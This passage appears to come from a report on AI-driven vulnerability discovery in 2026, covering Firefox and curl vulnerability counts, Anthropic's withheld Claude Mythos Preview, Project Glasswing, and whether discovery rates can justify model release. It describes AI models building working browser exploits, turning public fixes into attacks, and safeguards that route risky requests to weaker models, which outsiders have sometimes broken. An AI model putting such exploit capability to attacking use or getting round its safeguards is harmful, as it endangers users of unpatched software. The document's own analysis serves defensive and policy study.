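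Some or all of the rise in the autumn figures could come from this change in counting. Antipov (2026), in *Firefox получил огромный пакет безопасности*, counted almost 30 high-severity vulnerabilities in the mid-September release. By late October the number was 108, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to create records for vulnerabilities they find themselves.

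The late-September total in the table comes from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026). The later totals come from OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026), 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026), Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026).

| Release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
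|---|---|---|
| Firefox 157 | Late September | 76 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 |
| Firefox 160 | 10 November | 99 |
| Firefox 160.0.1 | 17 November | 2 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 |

Since September Mozilla has published a regular release every two weeks. The last three releases in the table fixed 376 vulnerabilities in six weeks, or about 63 a week, compared with about 99 a week in April and 5 a week in 2025. If the new entries count roughly the same things as Mozilla's chart, the rate had fallen by about a third since April but was still nearly thirteen times the 2025 average. Any release rule that requires finds to be rare would block a release at that rate.

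They are weak evidence against depletion, however, because Mozilla kept searching with new models. The number of fixes also depends on when engineers finish them. Mozilla numbers its bug reports in order, and the report numbers for the two flaws fixed on 17 November are about 20,000 apart, so one was probably reported much earlier than the other.

These totals also don't show whether the rate fell in old code, because Mozilla's advisories do not give the age of each flaw. The old bugs could be running out while most of the new finds come from new code, as happened in the projects that joined OSS-Fuzz, or the models could still be finding old bugs that built up over twenty years. Mozilla could find out by tracing each bug to the change that introduced it, as Ozment did for OpenBSD.

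Reports from other finders are more informative. On 14 July, Mozilla (2026) fixed two critical flaws for which exploit code was already public, though it knew of no attacks. The first twenty entries for Firefox 158 were all rated high. Outsiders reported eleven of them, including six from Amy Burnett of OpenAI. In November, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, 2026). By then, Mozilla had been searching for more than six months, ever since the first pass with Mythos Preview.

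Holley could reply that 81 is a small number. OpenAI reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel with the same model, more than twenty times as many. Months of work with AI may have left Firefox in much better condition than the kernel, and the difference between the two counts is probably the best evidence of depletion in the Firefox record. To be confident of that explanation, one would need to know how much OpenAI spent on each search. It would also help to know how many of the vulnerabilities the model found in Firefox were already known to Mozilla, and whether the 81 were in code that Mythos Preview had searched.

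Attackers can also study each fix to find the flaw it repairs. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before the release that contains them reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave such unreleased fixes to GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Using about $1,000 of computing power, the model identified the flaws and built an attack that could read files and steal saved passwords when a user merely loaded a web page. Across the experiments, it compromised six recent Firefox releases. Mozilla's shorter release cycle gives attackers less time to do this, but for a week or two a flaw that defenders have fixed can be more dangerous than one nobody knows about.

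### Removing whole classes of flaw

Gaynor disputes the idea that defenders can win by finding and fixing bugs, in a July 2026 post that does not mention Holley. His employer, Anthropic, sells such searches, so the argument goes somewhat against the company's interest. He argues that when a new technique suddenly finds very many vulnerabilities in existing software, all earlier beliefs about how many there were are wrong. Teams that respond by fixing them one at a time, he says, either fall behind or give up other work until the rate of discovery returns to normal, and then they are just as exposed to the next technique.

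In April, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) made a similar point, asking whether Mozilla was also changing how it writes software, since otherwise it would be patching similar bugs a month later.

Gaynor thinks a vulnerability is most useful as proof of a gap in a project's tools, which developers should then close for good. For example, web frameworks such as Django automatically neutralise any text that a page inserts into its HTML, so programmers cannot forget to. Gaynor concedes that not every flaw allows such a fix, but he counts six that do among the ten most common causes of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025, including the top three causes.

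Google's Android operating system is the best-known large test of this approach. Memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Vander Stoep and Rebert's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in languages such as Rust that prevent these errors, and left most of the old code alone.

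Vander Stoep and Rebert explain that this was enough because most memory-safety vulnerabilities were in recent code. They estimated that new code had 3.4 to 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. This supports both Gaynor, because Android stopped producing the flaws, and Holley, because old code improved as people found and fixed its bugs. But the estimate is based on vulnerabilities that earlier tools and people had found. The 15- and 20-year-old bugs in Firefox suggest that a better finder may uncover more vulnerabilities in old code than such figures imply.

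Firefox still contains a lot of old C++, and Holley says that Mozilla cannot stop everything else to rewrite it. OpenNET reports that memory errors caused most of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159 and 161. Rust would prevent many of these errors, but not all. Several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI found were in the part of Firefox that translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, and a translator written in Rust can still produce unsafe machine code.

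One of Mozilla's earlier design changes gives a more direct test against a new finder. JavaScript objects share properties through common templates called prototypes, and an attacker who alters a prototype can change how many other objects behave. Outside researchers had altered prototypes to escape Firefox's sandbox several times. Mozilla responded by freezing prototypes by default in the privileged part of the browser instead of fixing each case. When engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they saw many attempts at this kind of escape, and Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that the change had blocked every one.

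Mozilla made that change without knowing what the models would be able to do. No attacker, however capable, can alter a frozen prototype, whereas the rate at which flaws are discovered depends on who or what is searching. Removing a class of flaw can therefore support a release rule in a way that counting discovered flaws cannot.

The protection mechanism can itself have flaws, however. Firefox also isolates some third-party libraries with a system called RLBox, which checks every value that passes from the library to the rest of the browser. One of the bugs in Mozilla's sample allowed an escape through a gap in those checks. Before relying on such a barrier, a developer should have the unreleased model attack it.

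Removing a class can also be worth more than its share of the vulnerabilities suggests. Mozilla points out that one serious bug is usually not enough to take over a computer through Firefox, because an attacker must combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with an escape from the sandbox. Suppose an attacker with the new model can expect to find ten display flaws and 0.5 sandbox escapes. If the numbers follow Poisson distributions, the chance of finding at least one of each is

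(1 − e^(−10))·(1 − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 39%.

Fixing half of the display flaws leaves the chance at 39%, while removing a class that accounts for half of the escapes lowers it to 22%. Fixing five display flaws would still look like much more progress if progress were measured by the number of finds.

A release rule could therefore require that vendors of browsers, operating systems and other heavily exposed software have closed named classes of flaw, and that the model has failed to get past the barriers. The model's developer cannot make these changes, and most software has no maintainer with Mozilla's resources. Old router firmware, which often no longer gets even ordinary patches, would be as vulnerable to the model as before.

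## curl: one project's vulnerability reports through 2026

Mozilla's totals for Firefox are hard to interpret, partly because Mozilla changed how it counted. The curl project also changed its rules several times in 2026, but its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described each change as it happened, on a blog and in a weekly email called *Daniel's week*. curl is a data-transfer tool with about 176,000 lines of C, and Stenberg estimates that it has thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and games consoles. The project's security team decides whether each report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or no fault, and rates each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical.

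The table is based on Stenberg's release notes and emails.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days in cycle | Vulnerabilities fixed | Vulnerabilities per week | All bug fixes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 49 | 8 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 56 | 18 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 70 | 9 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 42 | 24 | 4.0 | 7.2 (first 23 days) |
| 8.24.0 | Due 9 December | 56 | 19 pending | 2.4 | About 9 (three weeks) |

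By 5 December, curl had published 69 vulnerabilities in 2026. *Daniel's week* of 18 September (Stenberg, 2026) put the total at 45, and the October release added 24. *Daniel's week* of 5 December listed another 19 as pending, which would bring the year's total to 88. The previous annual record was 24, in 2016 (*more views on curl vulnerabilities*). Stenberg's mid-November figure of 81 apparently counts vulnerabilities by the date the team confirmed them, which excludes several confirmed in 2025 and published in January.

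Stenberg's forecasts for the year were too low. In April he expected close to 50, assuming that the current rate would continue, and in May about 55. By September he was wondering whether the total would stay below 80. A reliability growth model fitted to the same data would have given an even lower forecast, because it assumes that finds become rarer over time.

### From the end of the bounty to the first Mythos scan

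curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February. Its bounty had attracted a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Reports became less frequent, but Stenberg (2026) warned in *Daniel's week* of 12 February that the drop might be temporary and due to the change of platform.

curl returned to HackerOne in March, and reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, explains that nearly all of them now involved AI but that most were good. The team confirmed 15% to 16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. The February lull had therefore revealed nothing about the number of vulnerabilities in the code.

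Another lull came in April, when the project went several days without a report. In *Daniel's week* of 24 April, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether there was some truth in jokes that higher prices for AI models were the cause. Chance could also explain the lull, since a project that averages seven reports a week should see a gap of at least three days about every three weeks.

On 6 May the project received its first report from Claude Mythos Preview, which somebody with access had run on curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). After several hours of work, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

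Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He also explained that the list was short because other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier bugs were already gone. This explanation is consistent with depletion.

But the June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for one release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that four were medium severity and 14 were low. One had been in curl since March 2001. Most of the other 17 were probably in the code that Mythos had scanned, since curl had released a version only a week before the scan. If the project had used that scan to estimate how many vulnerabilities remained, the estimate would have been badly wrong.

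The scan may also have led more people to search curl for vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), a security company that found six of the 18, says that Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted a lot of research. AISLE sells AI code searches and benefits from the comparison, but its explanation is plausible. If it is right, publishing a low count can lead to more finds, because people test the claim that a program is nearly clean.

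### A month with no reports and an empty scan

The maintainers were exhausted by June and accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August. Reports nearly stopped. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored the email. A release rule requiring four weeks without a find would have been satisfied before the end of July.

Several other projects whose security teams include Stenberg offer a rough comparison. They kept accepting reports in July, and the reports did not really slow down, so people were presumably still looking for flaws in curl too.

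The closure also explains part of the low figure for 8.22.0 in the table. Counting only the 37 days of that cycle when reporting was open raises the rate from 0.9 to 1.7 vulnerabilities fixed a week. The team had also stopped assessing reports a few days before the release, leaving what *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026 calls an extensive queue. In *Daniel's week* of 13 September, Stenberg (2026) reports that he had cleared the queue and had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities for the next release. An analyst could avoid both errors by plotting each vulnerability by the date it was reported and excluding the days when reporting was closed.

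On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that only three vulnerabilities were pending, that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) states that AISLE had sent the project 29 reports by the next day, and that within days curl's team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

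Fort works for AISLE, but Stenberg had published the empty result first, and curl's maintainers judged the reports. The company's longer record also supports the account. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other finder in curl's history. AISLE could still find more after its earlier discoveries, and in September it sent another 160 bugs that it did not consider vulnerabilities.

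The August scan was good evidence that Mythos, used in that way, had little left to find in curl. It did not show that other finders had little left to find, or that a different search by Anthropic would find nothing. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity flaw in nearly three years, having found it with the company's new OSS Scanner. Anthropic does not officially say which model the scanner uses. The flaw was probably already in curl on 24 August, because the project had shipped only one release since then and was still mainly merging fixes.

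### Raising the bar for low severity

Confirmed vulnerabilities can also decline steadily because the project judges reports more strictly. At one point in October the project was receiving about ten reports a day, and Stenberg decided to resist more of them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he complains that AI models try strange combinations of options that no real program is likely to use, and that people then report every unexpected result as a vulnerability. Publishing an advisory for such a case protects nobody and creates work for everyone who has to respond to it.

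In November the project confirmed that it was gradually raising the requirements for a low severity rating. It can only raise them so far, because people whose reports it rejects can appeal under the rules of the CVE system. The distinction between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug was already uncertain. On 17 April the team confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release and then reclassified it as "just a bug", as *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026 reports.

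The effect is easiest to see in the first scan that curl received after joining OSS Scanner. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic had rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw | 1 |

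Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, about 43% of reports had described ordinary bugs and about 15% had described vulnerabilities. At that ratio, the team would have confirmed about 11 of the 41 real problems as vulnerabilities.

The stricter standard may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic considered nearly all the findings minor, and its scanner may report more trivial problems than other finders do. To separate the two causes, the team could rejudge a random sample of the spring reports by the November standard. If it confirmed only half as many as it had in the spring, a halving of confirmed vulnerabilities since then would not be evidence of depletion.

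The project has made such a check easier for recent reports. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public on GitHub. Each report gets a label for its verdict, and anyone can argue for a different one (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). However, Stenberg finds reports harder to count now that most arrive on GitHub instead of HackerOne.

It also coincided with another quiet period. *Daniel's week* of 21 November reported that the project had received eight reports that week and confirmed none. That release cycle averaged 2.4 vulnerabilities a week, and at that rate about one week in eleven would have none. Two weeks later OSS Scanner sent 25 more findings, all rated low, and the team postponed them until after the December release. They will not appear in any count of confirmed vulnerabilities until somebody assesses them.

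### Stenberg's test for approaching zero

In April, *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposed two signs that a project is running out of bugs. If tools can find almost everything, they should soon find only recently introduced flaws, so newly reported vulnerabilities should become much younger. Developers should also have fewer bugs to fix. In curl, neither the age of reported vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall, so Stenberg concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs.

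The age test is useful because it depends less on search effort than discovery rates do. If half the searchers leave, the number of reports falls, but the ages of the flaws the others report need not change. A month without reports adds no ages, so it cannot look like progress.

In the worked example, the finder discovers each vulnerability at a rate of 0.05 a week, so a new vulnerability survives for 20 weeks on average. Once the finder has worked through the old code, the average age of its finds should settle near 20 weeks. In curl, the average age was about eight years, and Stenberg (2026) gave a median of seven years in *Daniel's week* of 8 May. By *Daniel's week* of 26 June 2026, after the 18 vulnerabilities in 8.21.0, the median had fallen but was still over six years, and the average was still over eight. Stenberg was convinced that the surge would end eventually, perhaps in six months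 or four years.

Those figures cover every vulnerability in curl's history, so they change slowly as new ones are added. The project had published 188 by the end of April. If the next 18 had all been brand new, the average age would have fallen only from 8 years to 7.3. A separate average for each release would show a change much sooner.

A low average age among newly found flaws can also be misleading. Stenberg notes that as soon as curl publishes a set of fixes, many researchers use AI to look for mistakes in them. Any flaws they find there are new, so if searchers did more of this and less work on old code, the average age would fall without any depletion of the old code. Even if today's finders had exhausted the old code, a new finder could still uncover more there, and the average age would rise again only after that finder had started work.

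The number of bug fixes is a weaker sign, as the last column of the first table shows. It fell from 5.8 a day in April to 4.3 in the cycle that ended in September. Anyone applying the test then could have concluded that bugs were running out, but the rate rose to 7.2 a day in the following weeks and to about nine by November.

The maintainers took time off in July, which probably lowered the summer figure. In the autumn, AISLE's list of 160 bugs gave them more to fix, and a growing number of volunteers used AI to help write the fixes. The count therefore depends on both how many bugs exist and how many people are available to fix them. By early December curl was still merging fixes at a high rate, so neither of Stenberg's signs had shown a lasting decline.

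### Whether the serious flaws are nearly exhausted

The totals may overstate the problem. A release rule might reasonably ignore flaws that could hardly harm anyone, and most of curl's late finds seem to be of that kind. All the vulnerabilities published between October 2023 and September 2026 were of low or medium severity. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a conference talk given in October, Stenberg (2026) said that new findings tended to be less serious. The November scan found problems that, as far as he knew, no user had ever encountered. On this reading, earlier finders removed nearly all the serious flaws, and AI tools are now finding the many trivial ones that remain.

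The flaw reported in September is the main evidence against that reading. It affected uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. A malicious server could pause an upload, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer while keeping the connection open. curl ended the transfer but kept a pointer to memory that the program then released. As the program shut down, curl could place new data from the server in that memory and follow the old pointer, which could let the server's data determine which code ran next.

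A successful attack would be difficult because the victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the malicious server, and the attacker has to know the type of processor and get data into exactly the right place in memory, which varies between systems. A crash is more likely, so the team rated the flaw high instead of critical. It still considered the flaw one of the worst in curl for a long time and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced the flaw a week before the release, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026 gives the final total as 24.

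One such flaw doesn't show that many more exist, but the long gap before it was only weak evidence that none were left. In late May, about 31 months had passed since curl last published a high-severity vulnerability. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a period without failures gives a 10% chance that somebody would find another within the next three and a half months, even if effort did not increase. Effort had almost certainly increased, since reports were arriving four to five times as often as in 2024.

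A severity-weighted curve is meant to cover both trivial and serious finds by giving each one a weight and plotting the running total. The result depends heavily on the weights. If low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities count as 1 and high-severity ones as 10, the October release scores 33, compared with 18 for June. If high-severity ones count as 100, October scores 123, and one flaw accounts for most of the total. A developer would need to base the weights on the expected damage from an attack, which is hard to estimate.

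Counting only high-severity vulnerabilities avoids that choice, and raising the bar for a low rating does not affect the count. But curl has published only three since 2021, or roughly one every two years. If search effort stayed constant, curl would have to go almost six years without another before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

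## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld while software was patched

The closest real case to the release decision described at the start began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity use only. Anthropic wanted them to start securing the most important software before models with similar abilities became widely available.

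### What the model could do

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser when a user asked it to. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training left it running overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

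Mythos Preview improved on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. In one test, each model made a single attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 less serious crashes, more than twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any. In another test, the models tried to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with the browser's sandbox and other defences left out. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

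Those 181 successes relied on very few flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the test had 250 attempts from different starting points and that nearly every successful one used the same two flaws. Separate runs of one model therefore tend to pick the same targets, which supports the hope that defenders who search with a model will fix many of the flaws that attackers with the same model would try first. But when the testers removed those two flaws, the model exploited others, for a total of four.

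In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this ability to build complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited rollout. A discovery curve would not have measured this ability, because it shows how many flaws have been found but not how easily someone can use them.

The UK AI Security Institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic reports that in another outside test, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Those testers concluded that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security, a more modest claim than the browser and operating system results might suggest.

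### The stated reasons for withholding it

Carlini and colleagues compare the model with the first large-scale fuzzers, which helped attackers find vulnerabilities, as people had feared, but later became an essential tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to follow the same course, but only after a difficult period in which attackers could have the advantage if AI developers release models carelessly.

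In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. Anthropic's stated condition for wider release was better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these first on a less capable Opus model. It set no release target for the number of vulnerabilities patched or the rate at which partners found new ones. Willison, a developer outside the programme, considered the risks credible and extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

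Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction either. Anthropic states in a footnote in the system card that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from this policy. The company tested Mythos Preview against the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research. It discussed cybersecurity in a separate chapter of the system card.

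Lbath and colleagues cite safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as setting thresholds for cyber capability, which determine the safeguards a model needs before release. The companies mostly judge for themselves whether a model has reached these thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" under its framework and gave it only to approved defenders, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its policy did not require this.

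A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a release rule based on discovery data concerns the vulnerabilities that remain in other people's software. If maintainers patched every vulnerability Mythos Preview could find, the model would be much less dangerous, but its score on a fixed test of hacking skill would be the same.

### How similar models reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. On 7 May it launched GPT-5.5-cyber and a programme for trusted partners (Epoch AI, *Data on cyber vulnerabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said both models could perform advanced cybersecurity tasks.

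Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 internally and had outsiders try to misuse it. It set the safeguards cautiously at first, accepting that they would also divert some legitimate security work.

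On the same day, Anthropic gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Both versions use the same underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Glasswing had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use its full cyber abilities | What limited misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
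| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners | Choice of partners, monitoring |
| GPT-5.5-cyber | 7 May | Trusted partners | Choice of partners |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Nobody, by design | Risky requests go to a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Selected defenders | Choice of partners |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone who downloads it | Nothing its developer can enforce |

No developer appears to have used a discovery rate to justify a release. Patching cannot explain the release of Fable 5 either, since most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Anthropic argued that the public version would refuse to help attackers, in which case the number of remaining vulnerabilities matters much less.

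That argument depends on the safeguards. Anthropic told Axios that Opus 4.8 was not capable enough to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 passes to it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic had published the day before, suggests that this is only partly true. In the study, several models were given 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with safeguards switched off. Opus 4.8 produced working exploits for two of the repaired flaws, and Mythos Preview did so for eight. Opus 4.8 is therefore much less dangerous, but it still needs safeguards of its own.

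Developers have also cited long periods of testing without a failure as evidence that a model's own safeguards work, but outsiders have sometimes broken such safeguards soon after a wider trial began.

Restricted and public models have since come to differ more in their safeguards than in their ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the company's later models on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted organisations, scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards removed. Mythos 5.2, available only to vetted users, scored 89.6%. The same underlying model is available to the public under the name Fable 5.2.

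### Vulnerability counts after April

If Anthropic had instead waited for discoveries to become rare, it would have seen no sign of this in the public catalogue. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

In the middle of the year, FIRST, an international association of security teams, sharply raised its forecast to roughly 66,000 vulnerabilities, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By the end of October, the actual count was 36% above the revised forecast, with two months of the year left.

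Disclosures of severe vulnerabilities also increased. Epoch AI tracks 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports that these organisations published about 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI later raised that earlier record from about 440 to 490 as organisations revised old entries, which would reduce the ratio to about three if the June count stayed the same.

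Mythos Preview was not the only cause. Poleg notes in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that the rise was already under way in February. Epoch AI adds that more people may have become interested in looking for bugs. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of records in each quarter of 2026 named an AI system as the finder, although Lbath and colleagues treat this as a minimum because most records name no tool.

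The increase came mainly from organisations reporting flaws in their own products. Their records rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties such as researchers and bounty programmes rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery of flaws so far. A company that finds its own flaws can also fix them without persuading anyone else.

Search effort also rose, so the count is less informative than Stenberg's test, which is whether the bugs people find become younger as old ones run out. In the software where Lbath and colleagues could date bugs, they became older instead. From July to October, finders reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the general rise in records, but old bugs also grew as a share of the total, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The evidence is strongest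 for the Linux kernel, where most records have a known age, compared with only 2% to 3% elsewhere.

Anthropic's own totals show a similar pattern. On 8 October it reported finding more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a total of 37,966 by 2 November. If the two figures measure the same thing, the company found up to 360 candidates a day between those dates, compared with an average of at most about 160 a day since April. Anthropic had also switched to stronger models and started offering scans to more projects, so the faster rate does not mean that software had become worse, but any rule requiring a low discovery rate would have kept the model restricted.

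### From 37,966 finds to 217 fixes

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and counted only 217 as fixed. The table shows the findings from discovery to repair, using the figures Poireault reports.

| Stage by 2 November 2026 | Number | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 | 100% |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 | 19% |
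| Neither duplicate nor withdrawn | 5,276 | 14% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 | 13% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 0.6% |

Most of the loss occurs before a maintainer is involved. Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 candidates by October, and said human capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. Arizona State's team had the same problem with the Linux kernel.

Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes than the ledger does. According to dashboard figures cited by Lbath and colleagues, also dated 2 November, maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 findings that an outside firm reviewed before Anthropic reported them, and 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. That makes 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports. The ledger lists almost the same number of reports, 5,083, so the two sources probably cover the same reports but differ in which ones they count as fixed, possibly because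 Anthropic marks an entry as fixed in the public ledger only some time after maintainers repair the flaw.

Maintainers had fixed only 4% of the reported vulnerabilities by the ledger's count, or 12% by the dashboard's. They had had little time to deal with many of them, because Anthropic had added 4,613 of the 7,349 ledger entries since September. But even if every fix belonged to the 2,736 older entries, maintainers would have fixed only 8% of those by the ledger's count, or 23% by the dashboard's.

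Neither total measures everything Glasswing achieved. Mozilla alone fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, which is more than the ledger's total for all software. The ledger must therefore leave out much of what partners find and fix in their own code. Garrity's 217 is good evidence that reports to outside maintainers were piling up, but it doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the programme fixed overall.

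Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were genuine. Removing only the 419 withdrawn entries from the ledger leaves 94.3%, so Anthropic may be counting duplicates as genuine. Removing the 1,654 duplicates as well leaves 72%. If the same share of candidates outside the ledger were genuine and distinct, Anthropic would have found about 27,000 distinct vulnerabilities, and nearly all of those outside the partners' own code would still be unpatched.

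This backlog matters more for a release decision than any fitted estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities. The developer already knew of thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities and knew that its model could find them.

### Who receives the report

The share of vulnerabilities that maintainers fix depends heavily on how reports reach them. The table gives part of Lbath and colleagues' comparison.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
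|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Google Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected by experts | 376 | 93% |
| Google Big Sleep | Selected by experts | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

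(Project Zero is a team of human researchers at Google, and Big Sleep is the company's AI agent.)

syzbot's fuzzing of the Linux kernel produced these results before AI models could find vulnerabilities, so a low fix rate for bulk reports is not new. The programmes also differ in the software they cover, in the severity of the flaws and in how long maintainers have had. The gap between Anthropic's two rates therefore doesn't prove that outside review makes a maintainer five times as likely to fix something. Project Zero might also get a lower rate if it sent thousands of reports instead of a few hundred.

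The comparison weakens the idea that early access leads to safe software. Early access worked well for Mozilla, which had engineers ready to act on the results, but far less well for projects that received a long list of findings from outside. Attackers can choose to target either kind of project.

Maintainers took about as long to fix each vulnerability as before. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, which have 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 cases. The steady annual pace was encouraging given the increase in reports. But the figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed, and no case in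 the sample was credited to an AI system, so they may be a poor guide to the thousands of AI-found flaws waiting in other queues.

### From a fix to a protected machine

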